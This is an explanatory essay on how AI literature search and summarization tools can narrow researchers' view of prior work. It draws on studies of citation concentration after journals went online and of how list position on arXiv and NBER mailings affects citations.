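# How AI literature search and summarization shape researchers' picture of prior work

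## How researchers find prior work and what AI tools add

AI literature tools search collections of research papers in response to a question, and many also select some of the papers and summarize them. Scientists use them to find out what other people have already tried, which they long did through library databases, reference lists and colleagues' advice. Hardly anyone can check the results against the whole literature, so how a tool works affects which ideas its users see as established, neglected or refuted. The worry that convenient search narrows reading predates these tools, going back at least to a 2008 claim that online journals had concentrated citations on fewer articles.

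### Citations, reviews and the size of a field

A citation is a reference in one work to another. It gives credit and lets a reader trace a method or claim to its origin. Search engines and hiring committees also count citations as a rough sign of importance, although a count doesn't distinguish researchers who built on a result from those who cited it to reject it.

A literature review gathers the earlier work on a question, either as part of a larger piece or as a publication of its own. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which a researcher chooses a topic, searches using databases, keywords and citation chains, reads the results, looks for patterns and disputes, and finally places the new project in relation to the earlier work. A researcher who makes a mistake in that last step may spend a year repeating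 a failure they didn't know about, or may never try an idea because they wrongly believe it has failed.

No one finds prior work by reading everything. In *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?* (2026), Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University who tests academic AI search tools, describes a search he ran on JSTOR, a digital library of journals and books. The system drew its results from a pool of 10,526 documents. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 44 working weeks. Most were probably irrelevant, but someone would have to open them to find out.

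AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers ask, for example, how to tell whether a model is concealing something from its testers, or whether good behavior learned in training carries over to new situations. The field is young, and researchers do not publish only in journals. They also release results as conference papers, preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review), AI companies' reports on their own models, and posts, some containing complete experiments, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A search tool built around journals is at a disadvantage here, though how large a disadvantage is a separate question.

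### Five stages between the literature and the reader

A tool can shape the picture of prior work at five stages: the index, retrieval, ranking, selection and summary. A work can drop out at any of them, as an invented example shows. A doctoral student is studying language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text on request. She wants to know whether a model that has learned to admit its mistakes to one overseer will also admit them to an unfamiliar one. She doesn't know that five works bear on this question. A famous paper reports that such a model will. A later study repeated the experiment and got the opposite result. A workshop paper examined the same behavior under the name "self-report". An obscure preprint found that the effect depends on how the overseer phrases the question. A forum post describes a failed attempt with a larger model.

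The index is the collection of documents a tool can search, and even a good search can't return anything outside it. In *Lost in the AI Search Maze?*, Tay (2026) puts the indexes of Consensus and Undermind, two AI search services, at more than 200 million documents. Consensus has agreements with publishers that let it search the full text of many paywalled articles. Undermind has only the titles and abstracts of those articles, so it can miss a finding that appears only in the body. Tay's larger concern is that academic indexes often have few or no institutional reports, technical documentation and ordinary web pages, so a student using an academic tool may be unable to find a relevant forum post. Coverage can also change. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Tay points out that publishers now have a commercial reason to close off the abstracts and full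 text on which these services depend.

Retrieval selects candidate documents from the index. The oldest method, keyword matching, returns only the documents that meet the query's conditions, so it can miss relevant documents that use different words. In Tay's example, a search for databases on the "cost of living" finds nothing if their descriptions use "consumer price index" (CPI) instead. Matching by text similarity avoids this problem. A model converts the query and every document into long lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together for texts with similar meanings, and the system returns the documents nearest the query. A third method follows citations from the starting papers back to the works they cite or forward to the works that cite them, so it misses any work with no citation link to those papers.

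Many tools combine these methods without showing the user. The Scholarly Kitchen's *keywords are not dead but discovery is no longer just search* (2026) describes systems that break a plain-language question into weighted keywords, named entities and embeddings before the search begins. In some databases, a language model first interprets the question, infers filters such as a date range, and then writes a keyword query. Tay (2026), in *AI Search capabilities in Scopus are expanding*, observes that if the interpretation is wrong, the results are precise and tidy but irrelevant. The student's tool turns her question into a search for "admit" and "mistake", so it misses the workshop paper on "self-report", which contains neither word. A similarity search would probably have found it.

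A keyword search returns only the documents that match, but in a similarity search every document in the index lies at some distance from the query, so the system has to cut off the ranked list somewhere. The semantic search in Scopus, Elsevier's curated database, shows 100 results. In Tay's JSTOR test, the system displayed 52 of the 10,526 candidates, about 0.5%. Primo Research Assistant, a tool for library collections, uses five. Users don't see papers ranked below the cut-off, so the student never sees the obscure preprint, which ranks 140th for her query. Users often cannot tell why a paper ranks highly. One of the eight researchers whom Nogueira and colleagues interviewed suspected that Google Scholar favored some papers because they already had many citations.

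Selection is the choice of which papers to cite from those already in view. A person scanning a page of results makes this choice, as does a language model that receives fifty abstracts and writes a review citing fifteen of them. Outsiders can rarely observe it. One dataset shows how often summaries by Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), cite each paper. However, *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) notes that the counts show patterns for the tool as a whole, not for single queries. A paper with a high count may have been chosen over others in the same results, or it may have turned up in more searches. In the student's case, the model receives both the famous paper and the study that contradicts it, but cites only the famous one.

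The last stage is the summary, which can include a paper but misstate its content. Tay notes that Consensus and Undermind generally use code to check that every cited paper exists, but that these checks cannot ensure the paper is described correctly. Anything lost at an earlier stage is also missing from the summary. Consensus displays a percentage that looks like a measure of agreement among researchers, but it depends on how the question was worded, which papers the search retrieved and how the system classified their findings. The famous paper in the student's case tested only small models on one kind of task, but her summary leaves that out and states that models trained this way are honest with any overseer.

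She ends with a firm yes and one source, although the five works together would have left the question open. She also can't tell from the answer why the other four are missing, and the remedy depends on the reason. Rewording the query might recover the workshop paper, and a longer list of results would recover the preprint, but neither would recover the forum post.

### Memory, retrieved papers and agents

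AI chat tools can produce references by three methods, and the results look much the same in the chat window. A language model without a search tool cites from memory, generating references from patterns in its training text. It doesn't search an index or produce a list of candidates that a researcher could inspect. It cannot cite work that appeared after its training, and it can produce a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist. The researchers Nogueira and colleagues interviewed knew this problem well, and one described copying titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to see whether the papers were real.

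A model can instead answer from retrieved papers, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The system first runs a search and places the texts it finds in the model's input, and the model then writes its answer from those texts. This process includes all five stages, and the reader can at least open the sources.

A literature agent is a language model that runs searches, opens papers and writes a cited review with little human help, and it can change its next search based on the results of the last one. Companies use the word "agent" loosely. Tay found that most academic deep-research tools he examined, including Asta's Paper Finder and the classic version of Undermind, ran a fixed internal routine and performed poorly on review tasks that did not fit it. He argues that most of the risk of fabrication is manageable if code forces the model to verify each claim against an independent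 source.

A model with a search tool still uses what it learned in training. When Tay asked a model connected to a library catalogue for datasets on audit reports, it searched directly for Audit Analytics, a product name it had learned in training. This is an efficient way to find a dataset. If the same thing happens with papers, what the model has learned about well-known work will shape its queries, and the resulting list of sources will partly reflect the training data even though it looks like the outcome of a search.

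The main tools in use in late 2026 differ in how many of the stages they take over from the researcher.

| Tool | What it searches | Stages it automates |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Scholarly records of all kinds | Retrieval and ranking |
| Google Scholar Labs | The same records | Retrieval and ranking, with notes on why each paper may be useful |
| Scopus AI | Scopus, a smaller curated index | Retrieval through summary |
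| Consensus | Over 200 million documents, with full text from partner publishers | Retrieval through summary |
| Undermind | Over 200 million documents, with open-access full text only | Retrieval through summary, with repeated searches |
| Ai2 Asta | About 108 million abstracts | Retrieval and ranking in one function, selection and summary in another |
| Elicit | Academic databases | Retrieval through summary, with extraction of findings |
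| Scite | Papers and the passages in which they cite each other | Retrieval by citation, with labels for supporting and contrasting passages |
| Gemini Deep Research, ChatGPT Deep Research, Claude's research mode | The open web | Retrieval through summary, including the plan of the search |

Only the general agents in the last row are meant to cover company reports and forum posts. Tay warns that their long reports can still omit important sources and overrepresent pages that are easy to find, and that the agents may invent references more often than the academic tools do.

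### How much scientists use these tools

Nearly half of the scientists in a survey published in September 2026 said they used some form of AI every day. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 researchers, who reported saving almost seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that only 7.2% said they used AI rarely or never, but adds that the team recruited through online panels, so frequent users may be overrepresented. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it verifying the output.

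These figures cover AI of every kind, including coding assistants and specialized scientific models. The best survey numbers on literature work are a year older. The publisher Elsevier reported in *how ai is transforming researchers daily work* that 58% of researchers had used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 37% the year before. Its survey of more than 3,000 researchers, *Researcher of the Future* (2025), found 61% using AI to find and summarize the latest research and 51% using it for literature reviews. These last two figures presumably count only researchers who already use AI, since 61% is more than the 58% who use it at all. If so, roughly a third of all respondents used AI to search the literature. Many were probably not using the specialist tools, since a parallel survey by the publisher Wiley found that general chatbots such as ChatGPT were the most common choice. Nordmedia Network's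 *Wiley Releases Comprehensive AI Guidelines after Global Survey Findings* reports that users often treated them as search engines.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages and writing another 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. About 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, and in roughly 23% of the messages about ideas they asked it to propose the research question. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, points out that the sample consists of people keen enough to enroll and that software sorted the messages without any human check. In the same article, the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik warns that using AI for ideas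 could draw research toward the same popular topics.

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found a similar pattern in the logs of Asta. Its users ask for ideas more often than users of an ordinary academic search engine do, and they ask it to identify unexplored directions. The answer to that kind of request depends heavily on what the index covers, because the tool has to infer that a direction is unexplored from not finding papers on it.

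### Concentration and two kinds of diversity

*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that most respondents to the Codreanu survey said AI gave them more insight from other disciplines, and about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Individual researchers can read more widely while science as a whole narrows, so the two need separate terms. Individual diversity is the variety of works that one researcher or paper draws on, and collective diversity is the variety that a whole field draws on. Citation concentration is the degree to which a few papers receive most of the citations. It is commonly measured with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared citation shares, which equals 1 when a single paper gets every citation.

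Suppose three researchers in a small field each cite four papers, with no overlap, for a total of twelve. The Herfindahl index of citation concentration is 0.083. All three then adopt the same search tool, and each adds the same two new papers. Each list now has six papers, a third of them shared by all three researchers, and the index rises to 0.093. A count of distinct papers would still suggest that the field had broadened, because it rises from twelve to fourteen.

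If each researcher, short of time, then drops one of the original four papers, each list still has five papers, one more than at the start. But the field as a whole now draws on eleven papers instead of twelve, and the index rises to 0.12. If surveyed, all three researchers would truthfully report that the tool has widened their reading.

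## What the move to online journals did to citation

Academic journals moved from paper to the web over roughly a decade from the mid-1990s, each on its own schedule. Some put decades of back issues online at once, while others started with recent volumes. Because of these differences, researchers could compare what scholars cited before and after an archive became searchable. Evans (2008) made this comparison on a large scale in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* and concluded that scholars cited a narrower range of work once more of it was online.

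### Evans's estimates

James Evans, a sociologist then at the University of Chicago, combined two sets of records. Citation indexes gave him the references in articles from about 6,000 highly cited journals, going back to 1945. A directory called Fulltext Sources Online showed, from 1998 onward, which journals were online, how far back their online issues went, and whether access was free or through a commercial archive. Together they covered 34 million articles.

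Evans compared each journal, and each subfield, only with itself at other times. Comparing online journals with print journals would have been misleading because they can differ in other ways, such as their field. He used regressions to estimate how citations changed as a journal's online archive extended further back, after allowing for a general trend over the years and for the length of the citing articles and their reference lists. When he studied the age of citations, he also allowed for the age of the words in article titles, in case researchers had moved to newer topics.

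| Outcome | Addition to the online archive | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age of citations | 15 years, free and commercial | 5.6 years | Under 4.5 years |
| Distinct articles cited, per journal | 5 years, free and commercial | 600 | 200 |
| Distinct articles cited, per subfield | 5 years, free and commercial | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Distinct journals cited, per subfield | 5 years, free and commercial | 19 | 16 |
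| Herfindahl index of citations within a journal | 10 years, commercial only | 0.088 | 0.105 |

These figures, including the drop from 600 cited articles to 200, are predictions for an average journal or subfield, not observed declines. The number of distinct articles that scholars cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005, and Evans claims it would have risen faster if the journals had stayed on paper. Some of the predictions also reach well beyond typical conditions, so the direction of the estimates is more trustworthy than the endpoints. The average depth of online availability in his data was 1.85 years, with a standard deviation of 5, so an extra 15 years is three standard deviations.

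The Herfindahl index, the sum of squared citation shares, is easier to interpret as a number of articles. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally cited articles that would produce the same value. If a journal's 100 citations in a year go to four articles in portions of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the index is 0.30, which is equivalent to about 3.3 equally cited articles. Evans's average of 0.088 corresponds to about eleven equally cited articles, and 0.105 to between nine and ten. These numbers seem very low for an average journal in which scholars cited 632 different articles a year, probably because the average mixes very different journals. A journal that receives a single citation automatically scores 1, which pulls the average index up.

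Free access slightly lowered the concentration of citations among articles within a journal, whereas commercial access raised it. This result conflicts with Evans's conclusion that online access has much the same effect whatever its source. However, free access was associated with slightly more concentration among articles within a subfield and considerably more concentration on the subfield's central journals.

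### From browsing to searching

Evans's explanation is that researchers find articles differently online. In a print library, they went through tables of contents and turned pages of unrelated work, some of which proved useful. Online, they search for a topic, open the few papers that match, and follow links from those papers' reference lists. Searching makes it easy to skip older and loosely related papers. Following links leads to papers that colleagues already consider important, and researchers who take other people's choices as a sign of quality will tend to cite the same ones. This is cumulative advantage, in which papers attract more citations because they have already been cited. Evans concluded that, ironically, poor indexing had been one of the main benefits of print.

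His data did not record searches or clicks on links. He knew what was online and what scholars cited, and he relied on earlier surveys of library users for how scholars got from one to the other. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant and former science librarian, argued in The Scholarly Kitchen at the time that access alone could not be the cause. He blamed the tools that came with it, which rank papers by relevance or citation count and so signal to everyone what to read. If he is right, the effect of going online depends on which tools surround the archive, and an estimate from 2005 may not apply to later tools.

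Some direct evidence also counts against the part of the explanation that concerns age. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014) describes a study by Huntington and colleagues of access logs from OhioLINK, a library consortium. Readers who arrived at an article from a search service were far more likely to be opening an older one than readers who arrived by browsing. A journal's website usually puts its newest issue first, so browsing it differs somewhat from browsing shelves, but the logs suggest that search can lead people to older articles.

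### A rising trend and a negative effect

In the first replies to Evans, researchers argued that citations were spreading out. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, counted the citations to more than 27 million papers and measured concentration in three ways. The share of papers cited at least once within two years had grown, reaching 80% in medicine and 60% in natural science and engineering for papers published in 2005. The most cited papers also received a smaller share of all citations. In medicine, the top 24% of papers from 1990 received 80% of the citations, while for papers from 2005 it took the top 33%. The third measure, the Herfindahl index, had fallen for most of the century. In the humanities, however, citations went to a very small share of articles, and there was no clear trend.

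The fall in the Herfindahl index is the weakest of these results, because the index drops whenever a literature grows. If the journal whose four articles received 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of citations doubled in size, its eight articles might receive 20%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%. Citations would be just as unequally divided, but the index would halve from 0.30 to 0.15. Larivière and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the index rose during both world wars, when fewer papers came out. Their figures on the share of papers needed to account for 80% of citations are more persuasive, because they are based on all published papers, including uncited ones.

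Gingras, Larivière and Archambault also reported in a letter to *Science*, *Literature Citations in the Internet Era* (2009), that the median age of references in science and engineering had risen from 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004. They suggested that Evans had observed a temporary effect. In nuclear physics and astrophysics, which went online early, references became younger for some years in the 1990s and then older again from 2000 to 2007.

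Evans replied that he accepted the long-run trend and had allowed for it. His estimates compared citations with what "would have occurred had they not gone online". Both sides could be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in 1998 scholars cite 400 different articles from each of two journals. One journal stays on paper, and because science is growing, the number rises to 600 by 2005. The other goes online and reaches only 500. The total has grown from 800 to 1,100, but someone comparing the two journals would conclude that going online reduced the second journal's count by 100, a sixth of what it would otherwise have been.

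The estimate of 100 is right only if the online journal would also have reached 600 had it stayed on paper. If its field was growing more slowly for some other reason, the web did not cause the shortfall in articles. Evans's regressions use the general time trend as the comparison in place of the paper journal, so the results depend heavily on whether that trend fits each journal.

Larivière and colleagues conceded that they had not tested the effect of online availability. But they argued that with most journals online, a strong effect should be visible in the totals, and that because it was not, Evans's finding was either marginal or an artefact. This argument has some force because Evans's estimates are so large. If five more years of free and commercial access cut the number of cited articles from 600 to 200, that number would otherwise have had to triple for the totals to stay level.

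### Whether narrow reading is efficient

Other critics accepted Evans's numbers but questioned whether the change was harmful. The philosopher of science K. Brad Wray compared science to natural selection, in which relatively few offspring go on to reproduce. He argued that few papers affect later work in any case, so researchers who cite fewer papers may just be wasting less time on reading that has little to do with their own research. Stevan Harnad, a campaigner for free access to research, argued in a comment on Evans's article that researchers used to cite what their libraries could afford. Once they can open everything, he suggested, they can choose the best papers, and citations will concentrate on those.

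Von Bartheld, Collin and Güntürkün objected to Evans's inference that narrower citation meant faster consensus. Scholars cite a paper to confirm a result, to refute it, to give background or to credit a technique, and Evans had counted all these citations alike. Evans agreed that he had not identified the purpose of each reference, and said that further progress would require studying the statements in the articles.

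Hanne Andersen, another philosopher of science, took a middle position based on Thomas Kuhn's account of how science develops. She argued that a narrow focus on closely related findings helps researchers make full use of an accepted theory while they are working out its details. But it gets in the way when they meet results that the theory cannot explain, because they then need several different approaches at once. Evans doubted that a narrow focus helps even with working out the details. He answered that this work also depends on scattered facts, and cited an estimate that journals had published more than a billion molecular interactions in 25 years, far more than any researcher could track down.

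The disagreement is over whether the papers that drop out of view are worse than those that remain. Evans replied that online access gives researchers more knowledge of what their colleagues find important, but that nobody had shown it gives them more proof or better judgment. Citation counts cannot settle this, since they are the same whether researchers read a paper and set it aside or never came across it. The efficiency argument is convincing for papers that repeat a well-known result. It is much less convincing for a lone failed replication, which may have few citations and still be the most useful thing a researcher could read before starting a project.

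### Two tests in economics

Economists later used the same staggered move online to study a single discipline with better data. Boppart and Staub (2012), in *Online accessibility of academic articles and the diversity of economics*, studied 45,553 articles published in 50 economics journals between 1991 and 2009. They asked whether an article draws on more varied work when more of the relevant literature is online. For each article, they calculated what share of the volumes of the journals it cited had been online a year before it was published. They then compared articles from the same journal and year.

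They measured variety by the number of subject codes that staff at EconLit, a bibliography of economics, had assigned to the article, and by how closely its references were connected. If one reference cites another directly, the distance between them is one; if it cites a paper that cites the other, the distance is two. An article that draws on a single close-knit literature has many short distances between its references.

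On both measures, online access was associated with more variety. Moving from no access to full access added about 0.22 main subject fields per article, which is 39% of the increase over the whole period. The share of directly linked pairs of references, 25% on average, fell by 6.7 percentage points, or by 4.0 after Boppart and Staub adjusted for features such as the length of the reference list. The result was weaker when they compared authors only with themselves. The gain in main fields shrank to 0.06, and for fixed groups of co-authors only the finer subject codes still showed a clear effect. The method is also somewhat circular, because an article's own reference list determines how much of "its" literature counts as online.

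As Boppart and Staub point out, their finding does not contradict Evans's, because theirs is about individual diversity and his is about collective diversity. One of their checks suggests how both could happen. Articles with more citations to the five leading general journals covered more subject fields, and controlling for these citations and for citations to the article's own journal removed about a third to a half of the effect on subject codes. If economists all broadened their reading with papers from the same five journals, they would produce the pattern in the earlier example of three researchers with a shared search tool.

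*Does Online Availability Increase Citations?* (McCabe and Snyder, 2015) posed the more serious challenge to earlier studies, which had reported that online articles received several times as many citations as print ones. McCabe and Snyder collected by hand the dates on which 100 economics and business journals went online, and counted citations to them from 1980 to 2005. A simple comparison reproduced the earlier results, with online access appearing to raise citations by almost 300% in the median case. Most of this effect vanished when they compared each journal with itself, because better journals tend to go online first. Comparing each annual volume with itself reduced the median to 5%. It fell to 1% when they also allowed for the way citations rise and fall as a volume ages, and none of the remaining estimates differed reliably from zero.

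Citations to an average volume peak in the fifth year after publication, at about three times the first-year level, and then decline slowly. A regression that doesn't account for this aging pattern will attribute a normal rise in citations to online access if the volume goes online just before its peak, and a normal decline if it goes online after the peak.

McCabe and Snyder argue that Evans's models were exposed to this error. He had compared each journal with itself over time, but had not done the same for individual volumes, and had used a single time trend throughout. They also found that Fulltext Sources Online contained wrong dates and left out JSTOR, the most important archive in economics. They then copied the approach of a 2009 follow-up by Evans and Reimer, which had estimated that free access raised citations in economics and business by 26%. They found a similar effect, 33%,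 but it disappeared when they added the missing controls. This test shows that the method can produce effects that aren't there, but it doesn't directly rerun Evans's 2008 estimates. It measured total citations, while Evans had estimated the number of different articles cited and the concentration of citations.

They did, however, study the less cited articles in their own data, and their findings conflict with Evans's. JSTOR was the one platform with a clear effect. When the number of subscribing institutions doubled, citations rose by about 10%. Both popular and obscure articles gained, although the estimates for the least cited fifth were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. The proportion of articles cited at least once also rose. For articles published between 1956 and 1965, it rose by about 18% with each doubling of subscriptions, and the gain shrank to nothing for the most recent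 ones. Online access to Elsevier's back issues had no measurable effect. JSTOR started earlier and offered whole archives from many leading journals, which may explain the difference. Whatever the reason, the effect of going online seems to have varied by platform.

### Older articles and lesser-known journals

In 2014 the team behind Google Scholar published two studies that presented online search as a cause of wider reading. Verstak and colleagues found that articles at least ten years old received 28% of citations in 1990 and 36% in 2013. The share rose in 231 of 261 subject categories, even though the number of articles published each year had nearly tripled, giving researchers far more recent work to cite. The increase after 2002 was double the increase before it. The team credited digitization and relevance-ranked search, because publishers digitized most of their archives in those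 later years. They said their results contrasted directly with Evans's.

Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues (2015), in *Reviving the past*, complained that the Google team had not released its data or disclosed how many journals, articles or citations it had processed. They nevertheless found a similar pattern for 2003 to 2013 in an independent source, Journal Citation Reports. The trend is therefore fairly secure, but its cause is less certain. Davis and Cochran (2015), in *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, studied 13,455 journals and found that the median age of the articles cited in a journal averaged 6.5 years and grew by 0.13 years annually between 1997 and 2013. They noted that other researchers had traced the increase back to the 1960s, decades before digital publishing, so search engines cannot have started it. Search engines may have sped it up, as the Google team's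 timing suggests, but Davis and Cochran offer other possible causes, including a shift of funding toward applied research that builds on aging fundamental work.

The other Google study, *Rise of the Rest* (Acharya, Verstak and colleagues, 2014), compared citations to elite journals with citations to all others. It defined the ten most cited journals in each subject category as "elite" and updated the list every year. The share of citations going to non-elite journals rose from 27% in 1995 to 47% in 2013. The number of papers from non-elite journals among the 1,000 most cited in a typical category rose from 149 to 245.

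Phil Davis, writing again in The Scholarly Kitchen, attributed much of this rise to defining the elite as a fixed ten journals. If the literature grows by 3% a year, an elite of ten journals in 1995 should grow to about 17 by 2013, so the share held by a fixed ten will shrink. Leading journals were also publishing less, and eight prominent medical journals had cut their combined yearly output by 1,644 articles. A commenter who appears to have belonged to the Google team replied that hiring committees do consider a small, fixed set of top journals. The commenter added that growth alone could not explain why the number of highly cited non-elite papers rose by 204% in physics and mathematics but only 18% in the life and earth sciences, which had grown at similar rates. That is a fair answer on the differences between fields, but it doesn't settle how much of the overall rise comes from the definition.

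Larivière, Lozano and Gingras had reached a similar result in *Are elite journals declining?* (2013). The traditional elite journals still had the highest citation impact, but other journals were publishing a growing proportion of the most cited papers. Some of these belonged to the publisher of *Nature*, which had launched 37 more journals with "Nature" in their names that quickly attracted high-impact papers. Citations can thus spread across more journals while many still go to the most prestigious publishers.

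### Uncited articles and the disagreements that remain

The trend in citation concentration depends on whether uncited articles are counted. In *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) measured concentration in Web of Science records from 1980 to 2020 using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all articles have equally many citations and approaches 1 when a single article has them all. They calculated it both for the citations that each year's articles later received and for the citations that each year's reference lists gave to earlier articles.

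Whether citations became more or less concentrated over the period depended on the method. When the researchers included uncited articles, concentration fell by 5% to 8%, whether they looked forward or looked back from reference lists. When they excluded uncited articles, concentration fell slightly or stayed level when they looked forward, but rose by 4% to 7% when they looked back.

A small invented example shows why. In one year a field publishes ten articles; five receive four citations each and five receive none. In a later year, five of the ten again receive four each, but three receive one and two receive none. The Gini coefficient for all ten articles falls from 0.50 to 0.40 because fewer articles are uncited. Among the cited articles alone, it rises from 0 to 0.24 because three of them have far fewer citations than the other five. The Herfindahl index also ignores uncited articles,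 but it falls from 0.20 to 0.16 because the citations are spread across eight articles instead of five.

The share of articles still uncited by other researchers after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the growth of research in Europe and Asia, whose researchers supply many of the first citations that articles receive. That growth is unrelated to search tools. Kozlowski and colleagues favor counting uncited articles because these are part of the scholarly record, which seems the right choice for studying what researchers overlook. However, they note that Nielsen and Andersen had earlier found citations becoming more concentrated on the most cited authors, even while spreading out across articles.

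Kozlowski and colleagues say that Evans found concentration and Larivière and colleagues found dispersion because they treated uncited articles differently. That can be only part of the reason, because Larivière and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl index from reference lists, as Evans had, and it still fell. The more important difference, which Evans named in his reply, is that they described a trend over time while he estimated a departure from it. Studies of the trend therefore cannot refute him, and his estimates give no reason to think that citations have become more concentrated over time.

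Evans disagrees with McCabe and Snyder about how going online changed citation, net of everything else. Evans found that it led scholars to cite fewer distinct articles, and said that this held in nearly all broad subfields. McCabe and Snyder found no overall effect on citations in economics and business, and found that the one platform with an effect brought more articles into use. Their dates are more accurate and their controls for aging are much stronger, so their account is more credible for those fields. The question is less settled in other fields. McCabe and Snyder report similar results for JSTOR's effect on citation totals in history and biology, but nobody in this exchange used the better controls to repeat Evans's estimates of distinct articles and concentration across all of science.

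## How ranking and recommendation steer reading

Good papers tend to be both listed prominently and cited often, so ordinary citation data can't show whether prominent placement itself increases citations. The best evidence comes from lists whose order has little to do with merit. arXiv, a preprint server, sends its readers such a list every weekday.

### First place by accident

Papers submitted to arXiv before 16:00 US Eastern time appear in that evening's list, and later ones appear in the next day's. Each list is roughly in order of arrival, so an author who submits seconds after the deadline will probably be at or near the top of the next list. In the early 2000s the astrophysics list averaged about 30 papers with full abstracts, and a normal browser window showed only the first two. A paper's position mattered for only one day, since arXiv's search results and monthly archives did not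 preserve it.

Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astrophysics papers listed first received 89.8 citations on average, against 44.6 for papers listed 10th to 40th. These averages exclude the few most cited papers and the many that were hardly cited. Dietrich considered three explanations. Readers might pay more attention to the top of the list, authors might aim their best work at the top, or the submission deadline might favor American authors, who were at work at 16:00 and whose papers were more highly cited anyway. The deadline could not fully explain the effect, because it was even stronger for European authors, for whom the deadline fell late in the evening.

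Dietrich (2008) used original submission times, which arXiv staff later recovered from server logs, to separate the effect of being seen from the effect of authors aiming for the top of the list. An author who wants first place submits within minutes after the deadline. A paper that arrives an hour and a half later can still land near the top, but only if few others came in before it or an administrator removed an earlier one. Among papers by authors in North and South America, those that reached the top three averaged 34.4 citations if they arrived within five minutes after the deadline and 26.2 if they arrived at least 90 minutes after it. Papers far down the list averaged 22.0. By these figures, being seen accounted for about a third of the early group's advantage over papers far down the list.

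Haque and Ginsparg (2009) repeated the analysis with medians, because Dietrich's averages had ignored at least three quarters of the first-place papers. In astrophysics, they treated submissions in the first ten minutes as deliberate and those after the first half hour as accidental, and dropped the ones in between. They also studied two areas of theoretical high-energy physics, which arXiv labels hep-th (the more mathematical) and hep-ph (closer to experiment).

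| Field | Citations, all first-place papers | Citations, accidental first place | Early downloads, accidental first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +53% |
| hep-th | +50% | +38% | +44% |
| hep-ph | +100% | +71% | +46% |

Each figure compares a median citation count with the median for papers lower on the list. The percentages are large partly because the medians are small. The 71% in hep-ph is the difference between 12 citations and 7, and the 38% in hep-th is the difference between 11 and 8. In astrophysics, only 147 papers reached first place by accident, compared with 510 whose authors had apparently aimed for it. When Haque and Ginsparg pooled the first three places there, the papers that had landed in them by accident had a median of 12 citations against 9, a smaller boost but a more statistically reliable one.

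Accidental first places were not entirely random, because these papers still tended to arrive in the American afternoon, and North American papers had higher median citations than others. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) therefore compared papers from the same continent. In hep-ph, European papers that came first by accident had a median of 12 citations, against 6 for those in the middle of the list, and North American papers had 14 against 8. In hep-th, however, North American papers had 12 against 11, and Asian papers had 8 in both places. Location can't explain the effect in general, but it may have inflated some of the estimates.

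The same follow-up found that papers at the end of the list also did well. In hep-ph, papers that came last without a rush to meet the deadline had a median of 12 citations, the same as papers that came first by accident. Some readers used a web page that showed the list in reverse, and others may have skimmed the middle and paid attention again near the end. About 85% of those who read the computer science list on the web used the reversed page.

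### From a glance to a citation

Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the extra readers on the first day produce a few early citations, which bring more readers and then more citations. The download figures fit this account, but extra downloads do not always lead to citations. In a randomized trial that Haque and Ginsparg cite, journals made some articles free to read, and those articles got more downloads but no more citations a year later. Branch and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, randomly chose papers to share with their large Twitter followings. Downloads immediately rose to about three times those of comparable papers. After three years the shared papers had 7% to 12% more citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

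Differences in audience may explain the contrast. Most readers of the daily hep-th list also write hep-th papers, while a free article or a popular tweet also reaches students, journalists and scientists in other fields, who may never write anything that could cite the work.

List order also appears to affect what specialists read. The National Bureau of Economic Research emails its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers each week, and it used to list them in the order they were ready for distribution. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) treat this order as effectively random. They found that papers listed first were about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. They think readers short of time skim the first few titles and stop.

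Kok, Lippi and Becker (2026), in *The Visibility Premium*, studied 1,456 articles in the *Economic Journal*. Articles in places 7 to 9 of an issue received 20% fewer citations within two years than those in places 1 to 3, and 28% fewer within five. The widening gap is consistent with early citations bringing later ones. From late 2015 to early 2025 the journal ordered its articles alphabetically, which helped to separate the effect of position from that of authors' names.

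Author names can have a similar effect. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, and readers often see only the first author's name followed by "et al." *On the Causal Effect of Fame on Citations* (Brogaard, Engelberg and colleagues, 2020) found that papers with a famous first author had more citations than papers whose famous author came second or third, even though the names were in alphabetical order.

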